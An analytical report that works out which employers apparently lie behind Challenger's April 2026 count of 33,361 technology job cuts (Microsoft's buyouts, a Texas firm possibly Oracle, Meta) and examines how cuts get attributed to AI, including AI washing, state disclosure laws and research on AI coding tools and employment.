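Two employers probably account for 70% to 80% of the 33,361 technology cuts that Challenger counted in April 2026. One is almost certainly Microsoft, which offered voluntary buyouts to about 8,750 people. The other is in Texas and may be Oracle. Meta's plan to lay off about 8,000 people was one of the month's biggest announcements, but most of those cuts probably aren't in the April figure.

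The companies behind the figure have to be inferred, because Challenger, Gray & Christmas named no technology employer in its April release. Andy Challenger said there only that technology companies "continue to announce large-scale cuts". But the firm also breaks down the job cuts it counts by state and by reason, and comparing those tables with the companies' own announcements rules out many possibilities.

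### What the companies announced

| Employer | Announced in 2026 | Size | Staff covered | Probable month in Challenger's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | January | 16,000 | Worldwide | January |
| Dell | March, in an annual filing | 9,400 to 13,800 (estimate) | Probably worldwide | March |
| Oracle | Layoffs began around 31 March, with no total | 10,000 to 30,000 in press reports | Worldwide | Perhaps April |
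| Snap | 15 April | About 1,000 (16% of staff) | Worldwide | April |
| Microsoft | 23 April | About 8,750 eligible (7% of US staff) | US only | April |
| Meta | 23 April | About 8,000 (10% of staff) | Worldwide | Mostly May |

Snap, which owns the social media platform Snapchat, made the smallest of these cuts. It laid off 1,000 people, according to a ranking in Oman Observer's *AI layoffs in the tech industry surge past 39,000 in 2026* (2026), and closed more than 300 open roles, according to HR Dive (2026). Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, wrote that the company had chosen to invest in what was most likely to create long-term value. He expected the cuts to lower annual costs by more than $500 million by the second half of the year, and said AI would reduce repetitive work.

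Meta and Microsoft sent memos to their staff on 23 April. *Meta, Microsoft look to trim workforces amid heavy AI spending* (Wagner and Ford, 2026) reported that Meta would start its layoffs on 20 May and also leave 6,000 open roles unfilled. Janelle Gale, Meta's chief people officer, wrote that the company wanted to run more efficiently and "offset the other investments we're making". She said Meta was telling employees early because details had leaked. A spokesperson confirmed the memo to NPR, according to OPB's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026).

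Microsoft offered retirement buyouts to US employees whose age and years of service add up to at least 70. It excluded people above senior director level and those on sales incentive plans. Its chief people officer, Amy Coleman, presented the one-off programme as an option for long-serving staff, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Offers First-Ever Retirement Buyouts to Thousands of Employees*.

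The number 8,750 is an estimate. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Offers Buyouts to About 7% of US Workers* (2026) cites a person familiar with the plan, who said about 7% of Microsoft's US workforce would be eligible, and reports that the company had 125,000 US employees in June 2025.

Oracle, which sells business software and cloud computing, was much less open. On 31 March it filed notice that it would lay off 491 people in Washington state (Pattanaik, 2026, *Oracle initiates job cuts amid increased AI spending*). CNBC reported thousands of layoffs the same day, and RTÉ said Oracle declined to comment.

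Oracle gave its reasons for its job cuts only in June, in its annual filing. It listed management and product changes, performance issues, strategic shifts and acquisitions, according to Cyprus Mail's *Oracle cuts 21,000 jobs in fiscal 2026 amid AI-driven transition* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Oracle workforce down by 21,000 in year amid AI-led restructuring* reports that the filing also linked part of the reduction to Oracle's use of AI.

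Amazon announced its 16,000 cuts in January, so they belong to the year's total but not to April's. The state figures support this, since Washington, Amazon's home state, had only 9,646 cuts in April across all industries. Amazon filed two WARN notices in April covering 1,599 workers in two states, according to WARN Firehose's *Monthly WARN Layoff Report* (2026), but these may be part of the January plan. If Challenger counted them as new, they would make up less than 5% of April's technology cuts.

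The Oman Observer's ranking also includes 4,000 layoffs at the payments company Block and 1,600 at the software company Atlassian, both from earlier in the year. Challenger had recorded only 672 FinTech cuts by the end of April. If Challenger counted Block's 4,000, it must have classified them under another industry, most likely Technology.

PayPal, another payments company, and Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, would also fit under FinTech. Challenger recorded no FinTech cuts in April and 5,731 in May, so if it classifies either company as FinTech, that company did not contribute to April's technology figure. The Block case shows that Challenger might classify them elsewhere.

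### Microsoft's buyouts and Meta's layoffs

Challenger publishes each state's job cuts for the latest month and for the year to date. April's cuts are the May year-to-date figure minus both the March year-to-date figure and the May monthly figure. The table covers all industries, and its last column comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *June Layoffs Cool to 45,849, Down 53% from May* (2026).

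| State | January and February | March | April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1,560 | 15,793 | 19,712 | 2,015 | 2,012 |
| Washington | 20,747 | 1,281 | 9,646 | 2,214 | 1,247 |
| California | 26,283 | 6,929 | 8,645 | 35,101 | 6,203 |

Several of the jumps in state job-cut totals match announcements by companies headquartered there. Washington's total is high at the start of the year, when Amazon announced its 16,000 cuts, and Texas's is high in March, when Challenger counted Dell's cuts.

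Washington's April total closely fits Microsoft's offer of buyouts to about 8,750 people in the state. Without those 8,750, Washington would have had 896 cuts, slightly fewer than in March or June. Challenger also attributed 9,295 cuts to "Voluntary Severance/Buyouts" in April, compared with 361 in the whole first quarter, 163 in May and none in June. Microsoft's offer would explain both the state total and the buyout total, and none of the other large announcements would.

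If so, the April figure counts everyone who was eligible for Microsoft's offer as a job cut. eWeek's *Tech Companies Cut 33,000 Jobs in April Amid AI Spending Push* wrongly describes the 9,295 as the number of employees who accepted a buyout in April. Nobody can have accepted in April, because Microsoft was due to notify eligible employees on 7 May, the day the Challenger report came out, and they then had 30 days to reply.

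Challenger does not seem to have corrected the entry after the offer closed in early June. Its total for buyouts was 9,819 at the end of both May and June.

Meta's planned cuts don't fit the April figures. Meta and Snap both have their headquarters in California, and their planned cuts total about 9,000, but Challenger counted only 8,645 cuts in the state across all industries. It therefore cannot have counted both plans in full under California in April. The state's total was also only slightly higher than in March and June, which leaves little room for even half of Meta's cuts.

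In May, California's total rose to 35,101. HRD's *AI-driven tech job cuts hit two-year high, leaving HR leaders to adapt* (2026) lists cuts at two California companies among that month's AI-related reductions: 8,000 at Meta and about 3,000 at Intuit, which makes accounting software. Cisco, a California maker of networking equipment, announced nearly 4,000 more in May, according to CFO Dive (2026).

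Challenger's count can include vacancies, and California's May total is high enough that it could also include the 6,000 roles Meta decided not to fill.

It is unclear why Challenger would have counted Microsoft's memo in April and Meta's in May, since both went out on the same day and the press reported them together. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said on 29 April that managers had "shared internally" their plans for May, so Challenger may have waited for a public statement or for the WARN notices, which Meta would normally have filed when it told staff on 20 May. But Microsoft hadn't published a number in April either.

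If Challenger had counted Meta's 8,000 cuts in April, technology would have accounted for 41,361 of that month's 91,387 cuts, or 45%. Technology's share in May would have been 34% instead of 39%, assuming Challenger recorded 8,000 cuts for Meta in May.

### What explains the Texas cuts?

Texas had more announced job cuts in April than any other state, and nearly ten times as many as it had in May or June. If an ordinary month in Texas has 2,000 cuts, about 17,700 of the April cuts still need an explanation.

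Most of the Texas cuts must be in technology. If none were, Texas alone would have had almost half of the 40,877 cuts announced outside technology and government. Government cuts can't account for the Texas total, because most of them in April were probably in the District of Columbia. The next four industries, warehousing, services, education and health care, had only 17,288 cuts combined nationwide.

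Republic National Distributing, a Texas-based drinks wholesaler, may account for part of the total. It filed WARN notices in April for 3,269 workers in three states, the most of any company on WARN Firehose's list. If Challenger counted all of them under Texas, about 14,400 cuts would remain.

Oracle is the best candidate for the rest. Its headquarters are in Austin, and a cut of 14,400 to 17,700 is within the 10,000 to 30,000 range that the press reported, according to Engadget's *Oracle laid off 21,000 employees over the past year* (2026). The timing also fits, because Challenger probably left Oracle's layoffs out of its March count when it had no total, and may have added them in April.

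Oracle's annual filing in June showed that its workforce had shrunk by 21,000 in a year. Challenger had used a similar filing to add Dell's reduction to its March count. But it can't have added Oracle's 21,000 in June, when it counted only 15,503 technology cuts in total and 2,012 cuts in Texas. It may have already counted Oracle's cuts in April, or it may have added them later. It may also have missed the filing, which came out only about a week before the June report.

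The main argument against Oracle is that it still hadn't published a total in April. Challenger would have had to rely on a press estimate, and those varied widely. The highest estimates can't be April entries for Texas because they are well above the state's total. The Oman Observer's ranking gives Oracle 25,254 layoffs, and eWeek's *Tech Sector Cuts 45,800 Jobs in March* (2026) gives about 30,000. Several smaller technology plans, or a further cut at Dell, could also explain the figure.

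Few of these cuts appeared in official notices for Texas, whoever the employer was. Employers there filed WARN notices covering 4,596 workers in April, less than a quarter of Challenger's total. WARN notices leave out many smaller layoffs, but an employer cutting 14,400 jobs in Texas would normally file large notices, so most of the jobs were probably elsewhere.

If the employer was Oracle, a large part of what look like Texas job cuts may have fallen on people in other countries, since the report covers US-based employers. Only about 49,000 of Oracle's 141,000 remaining employees work in the United States, and eWeek reports that some 12,000 of its layoffs were in India.

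The same gap exists over a longer period. The table compares Challenger's state totals with the WARN figures in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Map Shows US States Suffering Most Layoffs in 2026* (2026), which cover about two more weeks.

| State | Challenger, January to April | WARN notices, January to mid-May | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 37,065 | 11,239 | 3.3 |
| Washington | 31,674 | 10,335 | 3.1 |
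| California | 41,857 | 27,872 | 1.5 |

Challenger's figures exceed the official ones most in Texas and Washington, where it probably counted the large job cuts planned by Dell, Amazon, Microsoft and perhaps Oracle. Buyouts explain some of the difference in Washington, since people who choose to retire don't need a layoff notice.

*Washington state tech layoffs are second highest in the country* (Nickelsburg, 2026) cites another estimate, from the research company Revelio Labs, that just over 11,000 technology workers in Washington lost their jobs in the twelve months to April 2026. Amazon's and Microsoft's plans alone come to more than twice that number.

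State totals in the Challenger report are therefore useful for identifying employers, but they are a poor guide to where people lost their jobs.

### Dell's annual filing

Technology's March figure depended even more on a single company. Challenger, Gray & Christmas wrote that most of the month's technology cuts were at Dell, the Texas computer maker, citing the company's latest annual filing.

The firm didn't give the size of the reduction. If "primarily" means more than half of the 18,720 technology cuts, Dell made at least about 9,400 of them. Texas had 15,793 cuts across all industries that month. Assuming other employers made 2,000 of those, the upper estimate for Dell is about 13,800.

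An annual filing is an odd source for a monthly count because it usually gives a company's headcount at the end of its financial year, and the reduction is the difference from the year before. Oracle's filing, for example, shows a reduction of 21,000, from 162,000 employees in May 2025 to 141,000 in May 2026.

If Challenger took Dell's number in the same way, the entry differs from an ordinary layoff announcement. The people had already left, some perhaps a year earlier. The number is a net change in worldwide headcount, so it includes staff abroad, and new hires offset some of the departures. Challenger could also have counted the same jobs twice if Dell had already announced some of its layoffs during the year.

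Challenger counted Dell's job cuts in March, after the employees had left, but counted Microsoft's in April, before employees had decided whether to leave. Much of technology's March figure therefore consists of departures in 2025, and part of its April figure consists of departures that might never happen. The rise between the two figures is a poor measure of how many technology workers lost their jobs in either month.

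Annual filings help the count include companies that cut staff gradually and never announce a total, which could otherwise avoid appearing in it. For the yearly totals, a late entry is better than none. But readers are mistaken if they treat the month in which Challenger finds a reduction as the month in which it happened.

### The share without the largest employers

Removing Microsoft from April's figures lowers technology's share of job cuts from 40% to 33%. Removing the large Texas cut as well brings it below 20%. The table gives ranges because there are two estimates for the Texas cut, 14,400 and 17,700 jobs. The ranges are based on the assumption that a single technology company made that cut.

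| April 2026 | Technology cuts | All cuts | Technology share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 33,361 | 83,387 | 40.0% |
| Without Microsoft | 24,611 | 74,637 | 33.0% |
| Without the Texas employer | 15,661 to 18,961 | 65,687 to 68,987 | 23.8% to 27.5% |
| Without either | 6,911 to 10,211 | 56,937 to 60,237 | 12.1% to 17.0% |

Only about 7,000 to 10,000 cuts remain for every other technology company in the country, including Snap.

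These percentages measure how concentrated the cuts were. They aren't better estimates of technology's share, because the calculation removes the largest technology employers but keeps those in other industries. Big companies are also part of the sector, and a plan to cut thousands of jobs matters more than a plan to cut fifty.

Technology's published share rose from 31% in March to 40% in April because April's total included very large cuts at two technology companies, while March's included very large cuts at only one, Dell. Without Dell, technology's share in March would have been between 11% and 18%, about the same as its April share without the two largest employers. There is no sign in these figures that cuts were spreading to more technology companies.

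The year-to-date total is almost as concentrated. Amazon, Dell, Microsoft and the Texas employer together account for 48,550 to 56,250 of the 85,411 technology cuts announced from January to April, or 57% to 66%. For three of these four, Challenger probably used an estimate, a change in headcount or a count of people eligible for an offer.

Other trackers have the same weakness. Layoffs.fyi, which tracks technology layoffs worldwide, counted 45,800 in March 2026, about two-thirds of them at Oracle, according to eWeek. If Challenger counted Oracle's layoffs in April, the same layoffs produced a peak in March in Layoffs.fyi's data and in April in Challenger's.

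### Did the companies make the cuts?

On 20 May, the date it had announced, Meta emailed the employees it was dismissing in Britain, the United States and elsewhere, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Star's *Exclusive-Meta lays out details of May 20 restructuring in internal document* (2026) reports that layoffs and transfers together affected about a fifth of the workforce. Many of the transfers were part of a reorganisation around AI.

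Meta's reported headcount didn't immediately reflect its layoffs. The company had 78,865 employees at the end of 2025, 6% more than a year earlier, according to Meta (2026). It had 77,986 at the end of March and 75,472 at the end of June. But Meta (2026) explained in its second-quarter results that the June figure still included about 8,000 people affected by the layoffs, most of whom would drop out of the count by the end of September. Without them, Meta had about 67,500 employees, 13% fewer than in March. That decline exceeds the layoffs by about 2,500, probably because Meta didn't replace everyone who left.

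The outcome of Microsoft's offer is less clear. In its July results, Microsoft (2026) reported that the retirement programme had cost less than it expected. Fewer people may have accepted than the company had planned, or each departure may have cost less. The 8,750 figure is the number of people eligible, and would equal the number of departures only if all of them had accepted.

Microsoft also reported severance costs at Xbox, its games business, so it was dismissing people as well as paying them to retire. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, had said in April that the company's total headcount was lower than a year earlier and would fall again in the next financial year.

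Oracle had large layoffs in the year to May 2026. Its workforce fell by 13%, or about 21,000 people, and it spent $1.84 billion on severance and other exit costs, compared with $374 million the year before. The number who left was probably higher, since the company was presumably hiring for some jobs while it cut others. But the filing doesn't separate layoffs from other departures, and Engadget notes that it is unclear how many of those who left were US employees.

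## How many of the technology cuts were attributed to AI?

Challenger attributed at most 21,490 (64%) of technology's 33,361 job cuts in April 2026 to AI. The 21,490 figure is the total number of AI-attributed cuts in all industries, and Challenger doesn't publish how many of them technology companies announced. At least 11,871 technology cuts (36%) must therefore have had another stated reason.

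The state figures suggest that AI was the stated reason for more than 40% of technology job cuts. This is a rough minimum, and the published totals for industries and reasons are not enough to set a useful one.

### April's stated reasons

| Stated reason | April 2026 | Share of April cuts | January to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence | 21,490 | 25.8% | 49,135 |
| Closing | 14,782 | 17.7% | 52,187 |
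| Cost-Cutting | 12,912 | 15.5% | 28,894 |
| Voluntary Severance/Buyouts | 9,295 | 11.1% | 9,656 |
| All other reasons | 24,908 | 29.9% | 160,877 |
| Total | 83,387 | 100% | 300,749 |

AI was the top reason given for job cuts in April, for the second month in a row, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas. For the year to date, it ranked third, with 16% of all cuts, behind market and economic conditions (53,058) and closings. Fewer than 4,000 cuts separated first place from third.

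The share of monthly job cuts attributed to AI rose from 7% in January to 25% in March. In April it rose only to 26%, while technology's share jumped by nine points. Microsoft's buyout offer probably explains most of this difference, since it added about 8,750 cuts to the technology total but none to the total attributed to AI.

### Narrowing the range

Challenger gives each cut one industry and one reason but publishes the totals in separate tables, so the number of technology cuts attributed to AI is unknown. It would be highest if every AI-attributed cut was in technology.

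| | April 2026 | January to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology cuts | 33,361 | 85,411 |
| AI-attributed cuts in all industries | 21,490 | 49,135 |
| Largest possible AI share of technology cuts | 64% | 58% |
| Fewest technology cuts with another reason | 11,871 | 36,276 |

Microsoft's offer alone would account for about three-quarters of the 11,871.

The lower limit is zero. Other industries announced 50,026 cuts in April, more than twice the AI total, so in theory all the AI-attributed cuts could have been outside technology. That is very unlikely because, leaving out government, employers in the other 28 industries would have had to attribute more than half of their cuts to AI. Andy Challenger said in June that technology was the main industry citing AI, and in August that such cuts had been "limited outside of the Tech sector".

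Some AI-attributed cuts were outside technology. Andy Challenger named AI as the main reason for the year's cuts at chemical companies, which had announced 4,975 by the end of April. If "main" means more than half, at least 2,488 of the year's AI-attributed cuts were in chemicals, and at least 45% of technology's cuts had another reason. In May, AI-attributed cuts slightly outnumbered technology cuts, and Challenger, Gray & Christmas reported that companies attributed most of that month's 5,731 FinTech cuts to AI. But chemical companies announced only 101 cuts in April and FinTech companies none, so few of April's AI-attributed cuts can have been in either industry.

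The large Texas cut, which may be Oracle's, is better evidence. If a single technology company announced those 14,400 to 17,700 cuts and Challenger filed them all under one reason, that reason was almost certainly AI. Cost-cutting and every reason ranked below it had too few cuts to include them. Closings had just enough, but only if almost no other cuts nationwide were attributed to closings that month, and closings had averaged about 12,500 cuts a month in the first quarter.

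In that case, at least 43% of technology's April cuts were attributed to AI. One plan would make up between 67% and 82% of the cuts attributed to AI across the whole economy.

This estimate does not hold if several companies made the Texas cuts or if Challenger split the plan between reasons. If the company was Oracle, Challenger would have had to infer the reason, perhaps from press reports about Oracle's spending on AI, because Oracle gave no public explanation until June. The link to AI in Oracle's annual filing, quoted in Tech.co's *These Companies Have Already Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026*, later gave the label some support.

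### How Challenger files a cut under AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributes a job cut to AI based on how clearly the employer links the two. It described two cases from July 2026, only one of which it counted as an AI cut.

Visa said its 7% reduction was part of an efficiency drive and that AI was changing how its people work. Challenger listed AI as the reason for those cuts.

The 12 nursing posts that Montefiore eliminated were in utilisation review, the work of checking whether treatment is necessary. The hospital had adopted software from Datavant. The New York State Nurses Association filed a grievance and said in a press release that the hospital was replacing workers with AI. Hospital leaders called this "misleading". Datavant advertises AI tools, but Montefiore hadn't made clear which product it was using.

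Challenger listed the 12 cuts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)". It uses this heading when a company gives new technology as the main reason for cuts and alludes to AI without directly tying it to them.

Both the union and the hospital at Montefiore had a stake in the wording, because the union's new contract required the hospital to meet union leaders if AI was replacing the nurses. TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026) used the union's version in its headline. Challenger's caution was reasonable, but it is odd that Montefiore's cuts weren't attributed to AI when the hospital was already using the software, while Visa's were because of what the company expected AI to do.

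In 2025, Challenger filed 54,836 cuts under AI and another 20,219 under "possibly AI". The 2026 tables have a similar heading, "Technological Update (automation)", with only 1,353 cuts from January to April. If the two headings are the same category, these ambiguous cases fell from 27% of the combined total with AI cuts in 2025 to less than 3% in early 2026. Some of the growth in AI-attributed cuts may therefore come from employers naming AI where they would once have mentioned only "technology".

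### What one reason per cut hides

The reasons Challenger lists for job cuts overlap. "Artificial Intelligence" and "Tariffs" are causes, "Cost-Cutting" is an aim, and "Closing" and "Voluntary Severance/Buyouts" are ways of carrying out a cut.

Because a few plans are so large, the reason Challenger assigns to each one can greatly change AI's share of the cuts, even though the number of jobs cut stays the same. If Challenger had filed Microsoft's 8,750 buyouts under AI, the AI total for April would have been 30,240, or 36% of all cuts. If it had left the buyouts where they were and filed the Texas plan under restructuring, AI's share would have been between 5% and 9%.

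The AI heading also combines cuts made because software already does the work, cuts made because the employer expects that it soon will, and cuts made because the employer needs the salary money to pay for AI. Andy Challenger was referring to the third kind when he said in the April release that, whether or not individual jobs were being replaced by AI, "the money for those roles is". The figure of 21,490 is the number of people replaced by software only if every cut was of the first kind.

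### The case that employers overstate AI

*AI washing* means presenting ordinary job cuts as the result of AI. Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* that it is common throughout the economy. They found it in every story they examined about AI-driven layoffs among software engineers.

One of their examples is Block's 4,000 layoffs in February. Block's founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI made smaller and flatter teams possible. But the company had more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. A data scientist who quit also wrote that AI had brought very limited productivity gains.

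Snap is more relevant to April. Its chief executive mainly cited AI for about 1,000 layoffs, but an activist investor had been demanding cost cuts, and Snap had lost money in every full year since it went public in 2017. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI-driven cuts should fall on programmers and similar staff across the company, but about 150 of the jobs were in a variety of roles in Snap's augmented reality division.

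These cases are a good reason not to take the announcements at face value, but they don't rule out AI as a cause. A company under financial pressure may choose to cut particular jobs because it thinks AI can do them. Snap's layoffs were also at most 5% of April's AI-attributed cuts, too few to affect the total much.

The press sometimes exaggerates AI's role in job cuts. When Intuit announced 3,000 cuts in May, as well as deals with Anthropic and OpenAI, reporters linked the cuts to the deals. Intuit's chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI" and that the company was removing layers of management and jobs that mostly involved coordination.

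Narayanan and Kapoor also cite broader evidence:

- In one survey, 59% of US hiring managers admitted emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes, because it went down better than financial trouble.
- J. P. Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said that nine out of ten companies planning AI layoffs had no mature AI application ready to take over the work.
- In a Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives around the world, 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had actually put in place.

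Only the first is direct evidence that employers misstate their reasons, and emphasising AI's role is milder than inventing it. The other two mostly suggest that employers cut jobs too early. An executive who dismisses 500 people, wrongly expecting AI to do their work, has still cut those jobs because of AI. Challenger's label would correctly describe the motive, even though no software had replaced anyone.

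Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market analytics firm Lightcast, said in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) that labour data did not show AI replacing workers en masse. That is evidence against mass replacement, but employers could still have described their plans honestly.

Investors give companies a reason to talk about AI. CBS News cites Allbirds, whose shares rose about 600% after it announced a move from footwear into AI. That was a change of business, so it shows little about how investors react to layoffs.

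### The case that employers understate it

Employers also have reasons not to cite AI when they explain job cuts. New York's disclosure plan faces an obstacle because employers may be reluctant to admit AI-related cuts, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025). In Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025), Sarah Rodehorst, who runs an HR software company, warned of "real reputational risk" in blaming a layoff on AI.

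In early 2024, UPS gave differing accounts of AI's role in its layoffs. Its chief executive, Carol Tomé, told investors that new technologies, including AI, had helped make possible the largest layoffs in the company's history. A spokesperson later said AI was not replacing workers (Fortune, 2024). Challenger could reasonably have classified the cuts differently depending on which statement it used.

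More recently, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff that the company expected efficiency gains from AI to shrink its corporate workforce. Yet Amazon did not select automation as a reason when it filed layoff notices in New York. Neither did Goldman Sachs or Morgan Stanley, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026). The notices may have been accurate, since a company can expect AI to reduce its workforce and still make a particular cut for another reason.

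Challenger's count may miss much of AI's effect on employment, because an employer that stops replacing people who leave has no job cuts to announce. In a New York Fed survey, very few businesses in the New York region reported layoffs due to AI, but some had scaled back hiring because of it. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI affects employment mainly through slower hiring.

They also accept that AI has cost jobs at companies such as Chegg, which sells homework help, by reducing demand for the product. Such an employer might well blame falling sales, and Challenger could then file the cut under "Demand Downturn".

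Employers could therefore be exaggerating AI's part in their announced layoffs while the count misses many of AI's other effects on jobs. Andy Challenger said in August that naming AI "can win over investors while pushing current and prospective employees away". He thinks this is why companies went from hedging about AI to citing it aggressively.

For April 2026, overstatement is probably the bigger problem within the AI category, because many companies were by then advertising their use of AI to investors. If employers have become more willing to cite AI, the rise in AI-attributed cuts since 2025 also exaggerates any rise in AI's real effect, though there is no good way to estimate by how much.

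### Rules that make employers answer

Several governments have tried to get better information by requiring employers to report AI's role in job losses. These reports still depend on what employers say, but every covered employer has to answer the same question.

In March 2025, New York became the first state to ask employers filing WARN notices whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that answers yes must name the technology.

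Almost no employers in New York have ticked the AI box on their layoff notices. By February 2026 the state had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers, and none cited AI, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*. The state's labour department told Narayanan and Kapoor that by late May only Nespresso had ticked the box, on a notice covering 46 workers. Narayanan and Kapoor put total layoffs at about 25,000, lower than the earlier count, but the AI share is about 0.2% on either figure.

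In *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, Giella (2026) still reported in December that no notice had cited AI. That finding probably covers the first year, before Nespresso's answer.

The contrast with Challenger's 26% for April is striking because New York's question is, on its face, broader, covering all automation and asking only whether technology contributed. Part of the gap may come from different employers, since New York accounted for only about 5% of the cuts Challenger counted from January to April. The form is another problem. *New York WARN Act* (National Law Review, 2026), by lawyers at Hunton Andrews Kurth, notes that the state never amended the underlying law. Employers may not know whether they have to answer, what counts as automation, or whether automation must be the only reason for the cuts.

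A bill introduced in the New York State Senate in January 2026 would write the question into law. The legislature went further in June and passed the AI Labor Information Act, as The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026) reported. The act would require publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year how many workers AI had displaced, how many posts they had left unfilled because of it and how many jobs it had created. It was still waiting for the governor's signature on 27 August, according to New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

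Two other states have passed disclosure laws. Connecticut's took effect in October 2026 and extends WARN notices to cover whether job cuts are linked to AI or other new technology. California's governor signed a similar law, SB 951, on 30 September, and Giella reports that it takes effect in July 2027. California will also publish a quarterly summary of jobs displaced by technology. The state matters most for the technology sector because many large companies have their headquarters there. But the law leaves penalties and size thresholds unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026), so layoffs that were too small to require a notice still won't require one.

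There is no federal requirement yet. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in November 2025, and the Senate referred it to its labour committee. Members of both parties introduced a House version in June 2026. Neither had become law by early December, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in January 2027.

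The bill would require large companies and federal agencies to send the Department of Labor quarterly reports of layoffs and unfilled posts due to AI, as well as any hiring and retraining AI had led to, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Unveil Bill Requiring AI Layoff Reporting*. With reports from individual employers, the department could in principle publish the breakdown by industry that Challenger's tables lack.

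Andy Challenger expects companies to choose their words more carefully as regulation takes shape, which would make AI's effect on jobs harder to track through their announcements. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer who runs Guardian HR, told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

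## Why were technology companies cutting?

The best explanation for the big technology cuts of early 2026 is that a few very large companies were shifting money from staff to AI. This explanation is incomplete, because the layoffs saved little compared with what these companies were spending on data centres. AI tools that do part of employees' work, overhiring during the pandemic and ordinary business problems probably contributed too, more at some companies than at others.

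Employers' stated reasons aren't enough to establish why they cut jobs, since they have motives both to exaggerate AI's role and to play it down. But each explanation predicts different patterns in which companies would cut, when, and whose jobs would go.

### AI tools doing the work

If AI tools let a programmer write twice as much code, a company that needs no more code can employ fewer programmers. In Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2026) for March, Andy Challenger saw this happening at technology companies, "where AI can replace coding functions". If he is right, the cuts should fall mainly on programmers and others whose work AI does well, and output should not fall after they leave.

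There is good evidence that the tools raise programmers' output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A *pull request* is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to review. The company reached the goal in April 2026.

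He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI. Output rose by about 12% at first and kept rising as developers used the tools more. With strict controls for anything that affected everyone in the same month, the gain was about 50%, rather than the full doubling. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain, and the share of code changes the company later reversed stayed flat. But each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests, and human reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. The company also put no limit on spending on AI coding tools, so most employers would probably see smaller gains.

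A much larger study found that most of the extra code doesn't become finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The full set of tools, including agents that work without supervision, raised the number of *commits* (recorded code changes) by 180%, but the number of projects rose by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%. Projects and releases rose less because people still have to review the code, put it together and launch the product.

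With these average gains, a company that wanted the same output as before would need only 36% of its programmers if output is measured in commits, but 77% if it is measured in releases. It could also keep everyone and release more software, although Demirer and colleagues found that a rise in new apps brought no increase in total app use.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) measured employment directly, using payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks. Experienced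 workers had no comparable gap.

Critics offered other explanations when the first version of the study came out in 2025. Google economists blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). In the new version, employment growth for young workers was 17.9 percentage points lower in the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Controlling for exposure to interest rates only reduces this gap to 17.8 points, while controlling for education reduces it to 9.1. Some of the gap also opened during the pandemic, before ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the whole gap.

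Their most important finding for the Challenger figure is that the gap came from less hiring. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere, whereas a wave of AI layoffs would have raised it in exposed occupations. Challenger, Gray & Christmas reported that technology companies' announced hiring plans fell by 51% in the first four months of 2026, from 4,510 to 2,230. This supports the finding only weakly, because the numbers are small and few companies announce hiring plans.

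Workers exposed to AI may also be losing jobs they already have. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Hyman and others (2026), who found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among AI-exposed graduates in California.

None of the studies measures layoffs at the companies behind the Challenger figure. The study by He and colleagues measured code at one unnamed company. Demirer and colleagues measured activity on GitHub and in app marketplaces, and their data don't cover software that companies build for other businesses or for internal use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured employment by age and occupation, and the pattern they found persists without technology companies. A study would have to track a company's AI use, dismissals and output together to show that AI did the work of dismissed staff.

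Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, denied at a staff meeting on 30 April that AI tools were behind the company's layoffs, according to Miami Herald's *Mark Zuckerberg tells Meta employees AI tools are not driving job cuts* (2026). The day before, he had told investors that Meta was seeing "more and more examples" of one or two people building something, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Mark Zuckerberg Just Told 8,000 Employees Their Layoffs Are a Line Item* (2026). The statements could both be true, but each suited its audience.

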